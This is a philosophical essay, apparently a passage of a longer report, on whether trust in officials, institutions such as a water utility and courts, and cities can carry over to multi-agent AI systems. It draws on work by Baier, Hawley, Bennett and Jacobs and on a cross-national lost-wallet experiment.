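# Can a System of Many Agents Be Trusted? AI Systems Compared with Officials, Institutions and Cities

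## Trust, reliance and the question of what is being trusted

Trust is an attitude that people take towards those they depend on. It allows a person to leave something of value in another's care without watching over it, and it exposes that person to harm if the trust is misplaced. Philosophers have mostly studied trust as a relation between two people, but in everyday talk people also say that they trust a mayor, a court, the city they live in and, lately, an AI system. A mayor has a conscience and a career to lose, whereas a court consists of offices and rules, and a city has no single will. An AI system may be several programs that pass work to one another, with different programs shaping the result at different times. It is far from obvious whether the word "trust" can mean the same thing in all these cases.

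The philosophical literature on trust is fairly young. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the moral philosopher Annette Baier remarked on a "strange silence" about trust in the tradition she knew, and most philosophers who have written about it since start with trust between people. According to Carolyn McLeod's entry *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would consider it coherent to talk of trusting groups, governments or robots only if such trust shares important features with trust between people.

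A resident of a large city wants to know whether her tap water is safe. She cannot test it herself, so she has to depend on someone or something else. A chemist samples the water, measures the lead and bacteria, and signs a weekly report. The water utility employs the chemist, runs the treatment works and publishes the report under its own name. The wider city has plumbers and inspectors, doctors who would notice an outbreak, and neighbours who complain when the water runs brown. The resident can also ask an AI service on her phone, in which one program reads the sensors in the pipes, another compares the readings with the legal limits, a third searches recent complaints, and a fourth writes the advice that the water is safe to drink today.

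An agent here is a system, such as the chemist, organised to pursue goals based on its picture of the world. An aggregate is any collection of agents, whether or not it acts as a single agent. The utility's staff and the city's population are aggregates, and so are the programs in the AI service if each counts as an agent. A collective agent is an aggregate organised to form and pursue goals as a single agent. The problem of aggregate agency is when, if ever, an aggregate becomes a collective agent. The utility is also an institution, an organisation whose offices, rules and records outlast the people who work there. Its weekly report will still come out after the chemist retires.

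AI requires more precise terms, because "the AI" can mean several things. A model is a trained neural network with one fixed set of weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and context. The programs in the water service may well be instances of a single model. An AI team is a group of instances with assigned roles and a common task. The AI system is everything that produces the advice on the resident's screen, including the models and instances, their instructions, tools such as the sensor feed, and the software that connects them. The developer, the company that built the system, is a separate party.

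### Reliance without trust

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way, whatever the reason for its behaviour. The resident relies on the water when she drinks it, even if she has doubts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Holton holds that relying on an event means planning around the supposition that it will happen. Faulkner (2017) points out in *The Problem of Trust* that reliance can be forced, while trust involves some willingness to depend on the other party and to forgo precautions. Baier writes, "We can still rely where we no longer trust." In her example, someone has deliberately poisoned the food in a shop. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying, and may count on fear of the new security guards to deter the poisoner. A household with a single water main is similarly forced to rely on it.

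The standard example of the difference between trust and reliance is Immanuel Kant, who took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could tell the time by it. Baier observes that if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Faulkner explains that this is because Kant did not take his walk in response to his neighbours' dependence on it, and they did not think that he did.

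Baier's test for trust is whether it can be betrayed. Katherine Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), applies this test to a leaking tent. The camper has no good reason to resent the tent, though she may well resent the person who promised to mend it. Similarly, a corroded water sensor that gives a false reading is faulty, but a chemist who copies last month's figures into this month's report has wronged the people who drink the water. Hawley also distinguishes trustworthiness, the quality of deserving trust, from mere reliability. Trustworthiness is something to admire and to teach one's children, while reliability may have only practical value.

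The difference also affects what the resident can expect when something new happens. Kant's neighbours relied only on a pattern, and nothing in it would have led him to warn them if he had decided to walk at noon instead. Someone who had promised to pass the window at a fixed hour would have had a reason to send word. Similarly, a chemist committed to keeping the water safe has a reason to act when she finds a contaminant that is not on her list, while a machine that tests for the listed substances does not. Baier builds this into her analysis of trust, in which trusting someone means entrusting her with the care of something and leaving her some discretion over how to care for it. The discretion has limits, and a babysitter who decides to improve the nursery by painting it purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant well.

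Monitoring also shows how trust differs from reliance. Past some threshold, the more one monitors a person, the less one trusts her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the case of someone who trusts a colleague to drive straight home and then secretly follows the car. Insurance seems compatible with trust, since a parent can insure the car and still trust the teenager who borrows it. If the city sends duplicate samples to an outside laboratory, the resident has better grounds to rely on the report and less need to trust the chemist. Such checks are much of what makes public bodies dependable, so evidence that a body is dependable may show little about whether it deserves trust.

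Ordinary speech ignores most of this, and people say that they trust the tap or the bus. Faulkner calls this "predictive trust", meaning reliance plus a belief that things will turn out as expected. He separates it from "affective trust", in which the truster also believes that the other party ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason. Predictive trust can be disappointed but not betrayed, so this report treats it as reliance.

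### What trust adds

Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that trust is reliance plus some further element, but they disagree about what that element is. This matters for the water case because some of the proposed elements are much easier to find in a utility or an AI system than others.

Baier proposes that trust is reliance on another person's goodwill. In trusting the chemist, the resident accepts that the chemist could harm her through ill will or indifference, but does not expect such harm. Relying on the chemist's fear of dismissal would not be trust, since someone who wished the town harm might also fear dismissal. In a 1996 paper, Karen Jones kept the goodwill requirement and added an expectation that the trusted person will be moved to act by the thought that someone is counting on her. Both versions face objections. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel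 anything for them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. If goodwill means friendly feeling, it is too much to ask of a chemist who will never meet the people she serves, but if it includes conscientiousness and every other decent motive, it becomes what Jones later called a "meaningless catchall", and she gave up the theory.

Holton looks instead at the truster. *Contextual Trust* (Kearns 2022) summarises his account of trust as reliance together with a readiness to feel betrayed if the other party lets one down. The resident who would only be annoyed at a broken sensor, but would feel wronged by a chemist who faked a reading, has different attitudes to the two even if neither ever fails. The account also covers cases where the truster has little confidence. Holton describes shopkeepers who hire people convicted of petty crime and trust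 them, without any record of reliability, in order to draw them back into the moral community. But similar cases raise doubts about the betrayal test, because parents who lend a teenager the car while half expecting the favour to be abused may feel only disappointment when it is. People can also feel betrayed by almost anything, even a car, so we have to look at the thing trusted to say when the feeling is fitting.

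Hawley's answer, in her 2014 paper "Trust, Distrust and Commitment", is that the trusted party must have a commitment. To trust people with a task is to take them to be committed to it and count on them to follow through, while to distrust them is to take them to be committed but not count on them. If a colleague always brings too much lunch, Hawley can rely on getting the leftovers without trusting the colleague to provide them. Once the two regularly eat together and have discussed the next day's menu, the colleague owes her an apology for not bringing lunch. The motive for meeting a commitment doesn't matter to Hawley, so a chemist who is bored by the public but works carefully because she took the job on can be fully trusted. Commitments can be implicit, unwelcome or part of a role. Where there are none, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate, as when two armed strangers meet in a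 lawless desert and wonder whether the other will shoot.

Jonathan Tallant, in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017), gives a counterexample to Hawley's definition of distrust. A shopper believes that an online retailer will keep its promise to deliver by Christmas, but buys from a local shop because she likes to support local business. By Hawley's wording she is distrustful, because she has recognised a commitment and not relied on it, but she plainly does not distrust the retailer. Tallant therefore requires that distrust come from doubts about the other party, and lets trust include the belief that one could rely on the commitment if necessary. On this account, a resident who drinks bottled water for the taste need not distrust the water utility.

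Russell Hardin, a political theorist, thought that self-interest could be the basis of trust. On the opening page of *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), quoted by InterPARES Trust, he argues that I trust you when I think that you value continuing our relationship and therefore have your own interest in taking my interests seriously. He calls this encapsulated interest. Cook explains in *Trust in Society* that the account always concerns a particular task, so one may trust a neighbour with the mail and the cat but not with the car. The account also covers cases where the other party identifies with one's welfare. The utility might qualify if it wants to keep its customers' good opinion, but a monopoly's customers cannot leave, which weakens this incentive where the resident is most exposed.

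Faulkner makes a related point with an experiment called the Trust Game. One player has £100 and may pass any part of it to a stranger. Whatever she passes is multiplied, say by four, and the stranger decides how much to return. If the two will never meet again, the stranger has no relationship to protect and no interest in returning any money. Experimenters nevertheless find that people generally cooperate and think the stranger ought to. McLeod objects that encapsulated interest seems to describe only reliability. For example, an employer may treat the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them near him as objects of fantasy, and if they knew his reason they would not call him trustworthy.

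These accounts agree about Kant and his neighbours but disagree about the bored chemist, and they would also disagree about a utility or a machine. From here on, trust means relying on someone or something while also taking it to have a commitment it can understand and act on. A commitment is an obligation taken on, or a goal or value held, that guides what its holder does. This definition is close to Hawley's but narrower in one respect, since she thinks circumstances can give people commitments that don't guide their actions. It leaves open whether utilities and AI systems can be trusted. Requiring warm feeling would exclude them at the outset, and requiring only a suitable incentive would admit almost anything that responds to rewards. Jones also left the question open in 1996, in a sentence that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents,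 natural or artificial, can be trusted." She counted firms and government bodies as agents.

### The same words in AI research

Researchers who study how people use AI define these terms differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which trust is the user's attitude towards the system, measurable by questionnaire, and reliance is whether the user accepts or rejects its advice. Neither measures whether the system has any commitments. The behavioural measure also has a weakness, since a person may agree with the machine only because she had already reached the same answer. For example, a resident who reads "safe to drink today" and drinks the water might have drunk it anyway.

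Other accounts treat trustworthiness as a property of the system itself. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines it as the capability to uphold predefined commitments. A set of contracts spells out these commitments for each system, with different standards of accuracy or fairness for different uses. This is a sensible way to specify a product, but the commitments are held by the people who write the contracts, and a water pump can meet a specification without understanding it. Satisfying every contract would show that a system is reliable in the sense used here, but would not settle whether it can be trusted.

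Some authors conclude that trusting machines is a category mistake. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) cites Baier to argue that a robot can disappoint, through a malfunction or because people overestimated it, but cannot betray, since betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. This standard is stricter than Baier's own, which requires only a lack of goodwill, and it would mean that a careless chemist could not betray anyone either. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) raises the moral worry that calling the artefact trustworthy shifts trust away from the people behind it and can hide their responsibility. It proposes speaking instead of trust in relationships that AI mediates, so that any trust the resident has is placed, through the service, in the people who built and deployed it.

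### An argument to be tested

If trust needs a party with commitments, one can build an argument against treating an AI system as one treats a public body or a city:

1. Trust, unlike reliance, goes to something that can hold commitments and act on them.
2. An aggregate can do that only if its organisation lets it form and keep commitments as one.
3. Some institutions have such an organisation and cities do not, and people rely on each for reasons of its own.
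4. A complex AI system does not clearly have either the organisation or the other supports.

Conclusion: confidence in institutions or cities therefore does not carry over to AI systems.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of trust, so anyone who rejects the premise must reject the definition. Kearns describes accounts by Margaret Urban Walker and C. Thi Nguyen that do so, on which trust need not be placed in any particular agent. Premise 2 extends the requirement from persons to collections. A resident might trust the chemist, her supervisor and the plant manager each to do their own job, even though none of them has made a commitment that the water will be safe. If the utility has made that commitment, something about how the utility works must make the commitment its own, and the tests for collective agency are meant to identify what that is.

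Premise 3 combines claims that could fail separately. Perhaps no institution holds commitments in the required sense, or perhaps nobody needs to settle whether one does. Hawley argued for the second view, that little is lost by dropping the distinction between trust and reliance for groups, and Bennett (2023) examines this scepticism in *Trusting groups*. A city resident drinks the city's water with hardly a thought. If no collective agent has promised her anything, her confidence must rest on something else, and we would have to identify what that is before asking whether an AI system has it.

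The cautious wording of premise 4 limits what the argument can show. "Does not clearly have" is a statement about the evidence, and better evidence could overturn it. The water service might have a coordinating instance, written instructions and a log of every reading, which together look a little like an organisation. There may also be an outside regulator and a developer with a reputation to protect. Even if all the premises are granted, the conclusion concerns only a transfer of confidence. It would not follow that the service gives bad advice, or that people could never have grounds for relying on it that no utility or city has ever offered. For example, the same instance could be run through ten thousand simulated contamination alarms before anyone relies on its advice about drinking the water.

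## Trusting an official and trusting an institution

When the resident says that she trusts the water utility, she may mean only that she trusts the people who work there and relies on the procedures they follow. None of her trust then goes to the institution itself. Alternatively, the utility may have a commitment of its own, which she could count on even if she knew nothing about its staff. Suppose the utility's director promises on local radio to replace every lead pipe in the resident's street within two years, and then resigns. The next director has inherited the promise if it was the utility's, but if it was only the former director's, nobody is now in a position to keep it.

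### Group statements as instrument readings

Hawley asked what people would lose if they stopped distinguishing trust in groups from reliance on them. She began with published statements, which are the closest an institution comes to giving its word.

A person who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, so a false assertion can be a betrayal in a way that a false remark muttered in sleep cannot. A crowd can be informative without anyone taking such responsibility. Francis Galton found that when many people at a country fair guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess was more accurate than the estimates of individual experts. The utility's weekly report looks more like an assertion because it comes out under the utility's name, but it is hard to say who is asserting it. If a press officer reads it out, her job is to convey the utility's position, and she does not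 vouch for the lead levels herself. Hawley concludes that if anyone takes responsibility for the truth of such a statement, it must be the group.

She then asks whether we need to suppose that the group does. The resident could treat the report only as evidence, and believe it to the extent that earlier reports proved accurate. Some philosophers think this would leave something out if the speaker were a person. Richard Moran argues that because speakers choose their words, those words would be no better than doctored evidence unless the speakers also stood behind them. Hawley replies that an institution's statements come from internal mechanisms, and we can ask whether these tend to produce true statements. Declining to take an institution's word also does not insult the institution, as it might insult a friend, though it might insult the people inside.

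She therefore compares a group statement to a reading from a complex machine. The designers, operators and maintainers are responsible for the accuracy of its readings, but none of them asserts the reading, and perhaps none of them knows that it is true. If the utility divided the chemist's work among four people, each could do her part conscientiously without being able to vouch for the whole report.

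Miranda Fricker has proposed that when people commit to one another to be jointly trustworthy, they form a group that can give its word to outsiders. Hawley accepts that some groups work like this, but the proposal leaves out organisations whose employees follow good procedures without caring whether the organisation is trustworthy. It also does not easily account for a group whose members band together to deceive the public. Such a group seems untrustworthy, not merely unreliable, even though its members never committed to honesty.

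The moral side of the question concerns resentment. People do resent institutions, and Hawley thinks this is a mistake if groups can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. They can instead resent the people who founded the group, work in it or are supposed to oversee it, even without knowing who those people are. You can resent an unknown person for writing graffiti on your front door in a way that you don't resent the wind for blowing litter into your garden. A propaganda agency is a harder case, because its staff may be doing their jobs well precisely when they mislead the public. Hawley answers that the public can resent those who created the agency or keep it going. If no individual is at fault, people may still be angry about how their society is arranged.

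Hawley has a further reason for thinking that reliability is enough for public institutions, which is that we can require them to be reliable in all the respects that matter to us. We need a separate word for trustworthiness in people because we can't demand that they be reliable in every way that would be convenient. Kant's neighbours, for example, had no right to his punctuality. But requiring something of the utility, and not just of its managers, places an obligation on it, and an obligation that guides its holder is a commitment in the sense used here. To avoid conceding that institutions can have commitments, Hawley would have to add that such requirements are really addressed to people.

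Her answer was tentative, and she pointed out that being able to manage without a distinction does not show that there isn't one. Further work on collective belief and responsibility might still show that groups can be trustworthy in the way that people are. She claimed only that little is lost by dropping the distinction, so the burden of proof lies with those who want to keep it.

### Relying on an institution without trusting it

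Bennett accepts this burden. He starts with a town where people suspect a factory of polluting the water. A resident could read the company's public statements about its environmental commitments, go through the evidence it submits to the regulator, or have the waste water tested. What the waste water reveals doesn't depend on what the company wants. The company selects the evidence it submits, but the resident can scrutinise it. If she accepts the public statements, she is taking the company at its word, and it can mislead her in a way that waste water cannot. Bennett concludes that groups choose their words, so Moran's worry about doctored evidence applies to them too.

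He makes a similar point about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. Its reports cite their evidence at length, but few readers have the time or expertise to check it, so he thinks most of them have to take the panel's word. That doesn't quite follow, since a reader could rely on the panel's record as she relies on a barometer she doesn't understand. The factory case is stronger because, unlike a barometer, a company that knows the town believes its statements has a motive to start slanting them. Hawley could attribute that motive to the company's managers, but she could no longer treat the statement as the output of a mechanism that works the same way whoever is reading it.

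Bennett's clearest case of reliance without trust is a corrupt politician who counts on the courts and the anti-corruption agencies to fail, and plans his life around it. It would be odd to say that he trusts them. He doesn't care whether they fail because their officials take bribes or because they are incompetent, so long as they don't catch him. A citizen who trusts the same bodies believes that they are committed to preventing corruption and able to do it. People can also rely on an institution to do the right thing without trusting it. Someone who disapproves of drug companies' profit motive, for example, might have relied on that motive to produce a Covid vaccine quickly.

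Hawley's defender can reply that the citizen trusts the judges and investigators. Bennett argues against this that people can remain confident in an institution's commitments when its personnel change, or when they never knew who worked there. They can also think well of everyone in a large bureaucracy and still expect the organisation's own dysfunction to thwart them. So people can judge an institution more or less favourably than they judge its members.

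These cases refute the idea that trust in an institution is simply trust in its staff. They are weaker evidence against the combined view, that it is trust in the staff plus reliance on the procedures. That view can explain both cases, since a court's appointment rules remain when its judges retire, and a dysfunctional bureaucracy has good people but bad procedures. The contaminant that is on nobody's list is a better test, because the procedures do not cover it. Suppose it turns up just after the utility has replaced all its staff. If the utility has only a testing schedule and decent new employees, the response depends on those employees. But if its charter makes safe water its purpose, and new employees accept that purpose as part of the job, the institution gives them a reason to act.

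Clark (2024), in *The Foundations of Corporate Trustworthiness*, describes how this could work. An organisation can adopt what he calls constitutional principles, which limit what anyone may ask of its members. People who join offer to work within those limits, so the principles still bind as the membership changes. In his example, three friends who sell art agree that the work must be fun. When they hire a fourth person on those terms, he has no standing to propose fifteen-hour days, and the others would have no reason as members to agree even if he became their boss.

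### Three requirements for an object of trust

According to Bennett, anything that can be trusted must be able to make commitments, deliver on them, and respond to reasons that others give it. Delivering on a commitment requires understanding what it demands and combining this with information about the surroundings, not just producing the right result. Bennett includes responding to reasons because people who trust one another still talk things over. A person may leave a colleague to do a job and still expect her to listen to a suggestion about it.

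Bennett thinks many institutions meet all three. A company takes on an obligation to respect pollution limits by choosing to run a factory, and any institution that signs a contract commits itself. An employer that claims to pay equitable wages should have some idea of what this involves and take steps to do it. Trade union members often argue with their union about how best to pursue its aims, assuming it can take in their arguments.

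The water utility does well on the first two requirements. By supplying water, it takes on a duty to meet the legal limits for lead, and it has a laboratory to test its water against those limits and the means to shut off a main. Its ability to respond to reasons depends on details that a customer cannot see. A complaint about brown water has to reach someone who can change the treatment. Clark notes that if an organisation designs a role to take in only financial information, the person in it cannot raise any other concern. A complaints line that only counts calls has the same defect. A utility that heard from its customers only through such a line would be more like Hawley's machine than a customer might think from its friendly letters.

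A court takes on an obligation to decide cases by law, even when a judge would privately prefer another outcome. Most of its work is responding to reasons. It hears arguments from both sides and explains its decision, and a higher court can correct it. But it considers only reasons presented in the proper form by someone entitled to give them, so a judge would be wrong to act on a neighbour's letter. A court is weakest at delivery, since it usually depends on other bodies to carry out its orders. One might therefore trust a court to judge a pollution case fairly but have no confidence that the factory will pay the fine.

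Ministries are harder to assess. A minister can announce a target, and a new government can lawfully drop it, perhaps because voters elected it to do so. It is then unclear whether the ministry has broken a commitment or never had one beyond what the law requires. A ministry also may not control the money it needs to meet its targets. Clark's study of London's Metropolitan Police shows what can happen when a public body overlooks this. Drawing on Baroness Casey's official review of 2023, he says the force publicised a strategy to reduce violence against women and girls without funding it adequately, while the officers investigating domestic abuse had unmanageable caseloads. It met community groups to hear their concerns and then did little about them. The share of Londoners who trusted the force fell from 89% in 2016 to 66% in 2022. Clark argues that an organisation that invites people to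 rely on it takes on an obligation to be reliable, so the force made itself untrustworthy by promising what it could not do.

Bennett's requirements concern capacities, which a body can have but fail to use. If the Metropolitan Police could not make commitments or respond to reasons, it would be a mistake to call it untrustworthy; it would just be unreliable, like a leaking tent. Clark's criticism makes sense only if the force is the kind of thing that could have deserved trust.

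The weak point in Bennett's case is that much of his evidence is how we ordinarily talk about institutions. We say that a company understands its legal obligations, but a sceptic will reply that its lawyers understand them. The sceptic can likewise say that a union member who wins an argument at a meeting has changed the minds of other members. Whether the organisation itself understands or responds to anything is part of the problem of aggregate agency, about which Bennett tries to assume as little as he can. Some philosophers would not set requirements of this kind at all. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, treats trust as a basic stance and denies that it consists of reliance plus goodwill or a commitment.

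### Anger at banks and anger at bankers

Hawley's proposal to redirect resentment assumes that resenting an institution is a mistake. One argument Bennett reports supports this assumption. Some philosophers hold that when we resent someone, we want that person to acknowledge the wrong by feeling some of the victim's pain, and a corporation can't feel pain. On this view, the public's anger at BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in which the company's negligence killed 11 workers, was more like anger at a faulty machine than indignation at a person.

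The other argument draws on P. F. Strawson, who described resentment as a response to the attitude that someone's action shows towards us. A large company's negligence may come from incompetence or cost-cutting, neither of which is a personal slight to the people it harms. But Strawson said that we also resent indifference, and cutting corners on safety to save money looks very much like it. So the argument about feeling is the more serious of the two.

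Pouryousefi and Tallant (2022), in *Empirical and Philosophical Reflections on Trust*, looked instead at people's actual attitudes, using surveys about the financial crisis. In 2008 Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales asked a representative sample of 1,034 American households how much they trusted various people and institutions, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Banks scored 2.95 on average and bankers 2.60. If trusting banks were the same as trusting bankers, the two scores should have been about equal. But Hawley can explain the gap, because she allows for reliance on the group as well as trust in its members. A customer may think that bankers are greedy and still expect the bank to return her savings.

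Pouryousefi and Tallant use British evidence of anger at banks to argue that people do more than rely on them. They treat this anger, like a sense of betrayal, as a sign of trust. In *Public attitudes towards the UK banking industry following the global financial crisis*, Bennett and Kottasz (2012; a different Bennett) surveyed 1,066 people. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements from 1 to 5, one of which was that the banks' behaviour made them so mad that they felt about to blow up. With scores reversed for the two statements that denied any anger, the average was 3.67, somewhat above the midpoint of 3.

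The British survey does not settle whether people were angrier with banks or with bankers, because none of its four statements mentions bankers. The respondents were people interviewed in the street, bank customers, parents and their acquaintances, employees and Facebook users, so the average may not hold for the British public. Bennett and Kottasz also studied the banking industry as a whole. An industry is a collection of competing firms that has made no promises as a group, so anger at "the banks" may be a general feeling about finance. People also tend not to separate their feelings about a group from their feelings about its members. Research Horizons, a University of Cambridge magazine, reports that many branch employees are trying to serve their communities, but that customers assume they are like the "bad apple" bankers.

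Pouryousefi and Tallant also cite Olivia Nicol's interviews with 33 bankers, who mostly held "banks" responsible for the crisis and could not say where in the banks the responsibility lay. Pouryousefi and Tallant admit that bankers would be inclined to say this.

Even perfect data on anger would not show whether the anger is fitting. Tallant describes a child tricked into believing that her blackboard communicates with her. If the trickster makes the blackboard mislead her, she will feel betrayed by it. Her anger is good evidence that she trusted the blackboard, but it is no evidence that a blackboard can be trusted. Hawley never denied that people resent institutions, so survey evidence of such resentment does not contradict her. It does suggest that her proposal would be more demanding than she thought, since many people would have to revise how they feel. Researchers could learn more by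 asking what people believe an institution is committed to. Bennett points out that the American National Election Study already includes a question of this kind, on whether the government is run by a few big interests for themselves or for the benefit of all. Its question about wasted taxes is about competence, and a person could answer it without any view about commitments.

In a later paper, *On the possibility of a normative account of corporate trust*, Pouryousefi and Tallant (2025) accept that it matters whether blame is fitting. They argue that we can trust a firm only if we can properly blame it and it can, in some sense, regret what it did. Their example is Volkswagen, whose chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned after the firm misled the public about its cars' emissions. On this view, if only he and a few colleagues were to blame, nobody could have trusted Volkswagen itself.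 They compare the firm to a class of children who each talk at a moderate volume and together disturb an exam next door. It would be unfair to blame one child, so they conclude that the class is collectively to blame. But the teacher could also blame each child a little, and a class that had never agreed to keep quiet would have broken no commitment of its own.

Two proposals describe how a firm might regret something. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a corporation can have a working equivalent of guilt without any conscious feeling. Stephanie Collins regards an organisation as a physical whole with its members as parts, so it can inherit their feelings. Bennett thinks trust in groups does not depend on either proposal. If a colleague cares about doing more than her job requires, I can trust her to do it, but if she turns out to care less than I thought, I have no right to resent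 her. Trust can therefore exist where resentment would be out of place, so groups that cannot properly be resented might still be trusted.

### The person and the office

Trusting an official is complicated because she is a person who also holds a role. *Public Trust* (2013) notes that society consists of institutions and people in crucial institutional roles, as well as private individuals. An official's words can commit the person, the institution or both, and a listener may not know which. Clark describes how, at a meeting at the end of the Second World War, President Franklin Roosevelt promised King Ibn Saud of Saudi Arabia to adopt no policy on a Jewish state in Palestine without consulting both Arabs and Jews. Roosevelt meant this as a personal commitment, but the king took it as a commitment by the American government. Within months Harry Truman had become president and abandoned the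 consultation. Clark thinks the king's interpretation was reasonable, since a president who discusses policy with another head of state normally speaks for his government. Clark also thinks the episode made the American government less trustworthy.

An official can offer a conscience, which an institution cannot offer in the same way. The chemist can be ashamed of a false figure and refuse to sign the report, even if every procedure allows her to sign. People can also meet her, question her and watch how she answers, which gives them some evidence about her conscience. This advantage shrinks as more people depend on her, since few customers of a large utility will ever meet its chemist. The chapter *Trust in institutions and governance* argues that the social scale of a relationship partly limits what can explain or justify trust in it. The chemist also has a career at stake, but this is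 mainly a reason to rely on her rather than trust her, and it lasts only as long as someone might catch her.

Institutions have advantages that no official has. A contract that the utility signs today can still bind it in thirty years, when everyone who negotiated it has left. Outsiders can use its records to compare what it promised with what it did. It can spread a task over several people, so that water quality does not depend on one chemist's health or honesty. It can also keep a commitment that none of its present staff would have chosen. But it is harder to tell whether an institution has changed. Resignation removes an official who lied, but Winterkorn's resignation could not by itself show that Volkswagen would test its cars differently.

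In the lead pipe case, the resident needs to know whether the old director was speaking for the utility or only for himself. If the board had adopted the plan and set money aside for it, the new director inherited that commitment, and the resident can hold the utility to it. If the old director was speaking only for himself, she may feel let down by him, but the utility has not yet promised her anything.

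## Trusting a city

Someone was responsible for the promise to replace the lead pipes, even if the resident had to find out whether it was the utility or its old director. But if by "the city" she means the million people who live there, and not the council that governs them, no board or director can make her a promise on their behalf. Those people have never agreed on anything together. Yet she says she trusts the city, and she behaves as if she does. She walks home from the station past hundreds of strangers, asks one of them for directions, and leaves her bicycle outside a shop while she buys bread.

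### Default trust

In *Moral Repair* (2006), the moral philosopher Margaret Urban Walker calls this attitude default trust, an unreflective expectation that the people around us will behave normally. We have it in some places and not in others. *Trust in Future IT Environments* quotes her as saying that people feel relatively safe in what they call their community because they know what is normal there and what is out of place. They need not think that anything protects them completely. Kearns mentions strangers who make way on a subway platform, though no one enforces this, and strangers who tell you you've dropped your keys.

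Some of this is trust in the full sense. According to Walker, when we trust people we expect them to do what we rely on them to do, and to be at least dimly aware that others may hold them responsible if they don't. A man who walks past the resident is probably not thinking about her, but he would know she had a complaint against him if he shoved her off the kerb. Most passers-by hold a value that keeps them from attacking people, and a value that guides its holder is a commitment in the sense used here. So the resident can trust each of them, in a thin way, without knowing who they are.

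None of the people on a city's streets has committed to keeping the streets as a whole safe. Each is responsible for his own conduct, so if 50 people rob 50 others in a night, the peaceful majority have broken no commitment. A resident who expects the streets to be safe is therefore relying on a general pattern of behavior rather than trusting it, even though she could trust the people individually.

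Walker also describes a more diffuse kind of default trust, which fits organisations better than cities. In Kearns's example, an airline sells the same seat twice and turns a passenger away at the gate. She is angry, but she was counting on the airline rather than on any particular clerk. The airline is supposed to train and equip whoever fills its posts. The water utility trains and equips its chemists in the same way, but nobody trains or appoints passers-by.

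Default trust is easy to exploit because people give it without reflection. *Moral Repair* discusses a confidence man who gets money from his victims by pretending to trust them, which prompts them to trust him.

### How a street builds confidence

Walker's account does not explain why people have default trust on one street and lack it on the next. Jane Jacobs, a writer who campaigned to save old Manhattan neighbourhoods from redevelopment, offers an explanation in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961). She described the trust of a street as an almost unconscious assumption that others will back you up if you have to step in, for example to protect a stranger. She thought it grew out of many small public contacts. People stop at the bar for a beer, take advice from the grocer, compare opinions at the bakery and nod to the boys on the front steps. Nearly all of these contacts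 are trivial, but over the years people come to know one another's public character without entering one another's private lives.

Jacobs's most striking evidence comes from a wide street in East Harlem, where people of roughly the same incomes and races lived on both sides. The old side was full of shops and people loitering, and the adults there kept the children under control. On the other side, next to a new housing project, children sprayed water from an open fire hydrant at passers-by, at cars and through the windows of people's homes, and nobody dared to stop them. The children were anonymous, and an adult who scolded them could not tell whether anyone would support her or take revenge. Jacobs also cites a report on a New York housing project whose planners had supplied meeting rooms, games rooms and benches. A local school principal said that the parents' association had been very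 strong before the project was built and now had very few active members. Jacobs chose these individual cases while arguing for a position, so they illustrate her explanation more than they prove it.

Jacobs's best-known example suggests that this kind of trust fits the definition used here, although her statement that it "implies no private commitments" seems to exclude it. When friends needed to get into her flat while she was out, she left the key with Joe Cornacchia, who ran the delicatessen across the street and usually had a dozen or so of his neighbours' keys in a special drawer. She chose him because he was responsible and took no interest in whom she let in. Cornacchia had taken on a narrow obligation, and if he had handed the key to a burglar, Jacobs could have said that he betrayed her. She was ruling out the wider entanglement that comes with private friendship.

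So some of what people call trust in a street is ordinary trust in shopkeepers they know by name. Trusting the resulting order is different, because no one is in charge of it. Jacobs thought the police were necessary but were not the main keepers of the peace on city streets. She attributed the peace to a "bewildering number of components", most of them specialised, whose joint effect nobody had planned. A newcomer walking down the street benefits from Cornacchia's presence at his window without having any relationship with him.

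### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

Jacobs wrote mostly about streets she knew. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reported a field experiment on how people in 355 cities across 40 countries treat a stranger's property. Research assistants took 17,303 wallets into banks, museums and theatres, post offices, hotels, and public offices such as police stations and courts. They told an employee at the counter that they had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left in a hurry without giving a name.

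The wallets were transparent card cases, so the employee could see what was inside. Each held a key, a grocery list in the local language and three business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some held no money, and others held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers gave each wallet its own email address and counted it as reported if a message arrived within 100 days.

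Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. Across the three countries combined, the rates were 46% with no money, 61% with the small sum and 72% with the large one.

Fear of getting caught does not seem to explain this, because neither security cameras nor onlookers made much difference to the effect of the money. Employees who reported wallets generally did not keep the cash, since the wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98% of their money. Leaving out the key, which is useful only to the owner, lowered the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points, so employees apparently cared about the owner's loss. In separate surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would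 feel more like stealing if it held more money. Cohn and colleagues conclude that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that this dislike can outweigh the larger gain from keeping a wallet with more money.

Few people expected this rise. The researchers asked 299 people to predict the American results, with a cash bonus for accuracy, and on average they expected the rate to fall from 73% for empty wallets to 55% for the fullest. The predictions of 279 leading academic economists were somewhat better but also missed the rise. People can evidently live comfortably among strangers while being wrong about how strangers behave.

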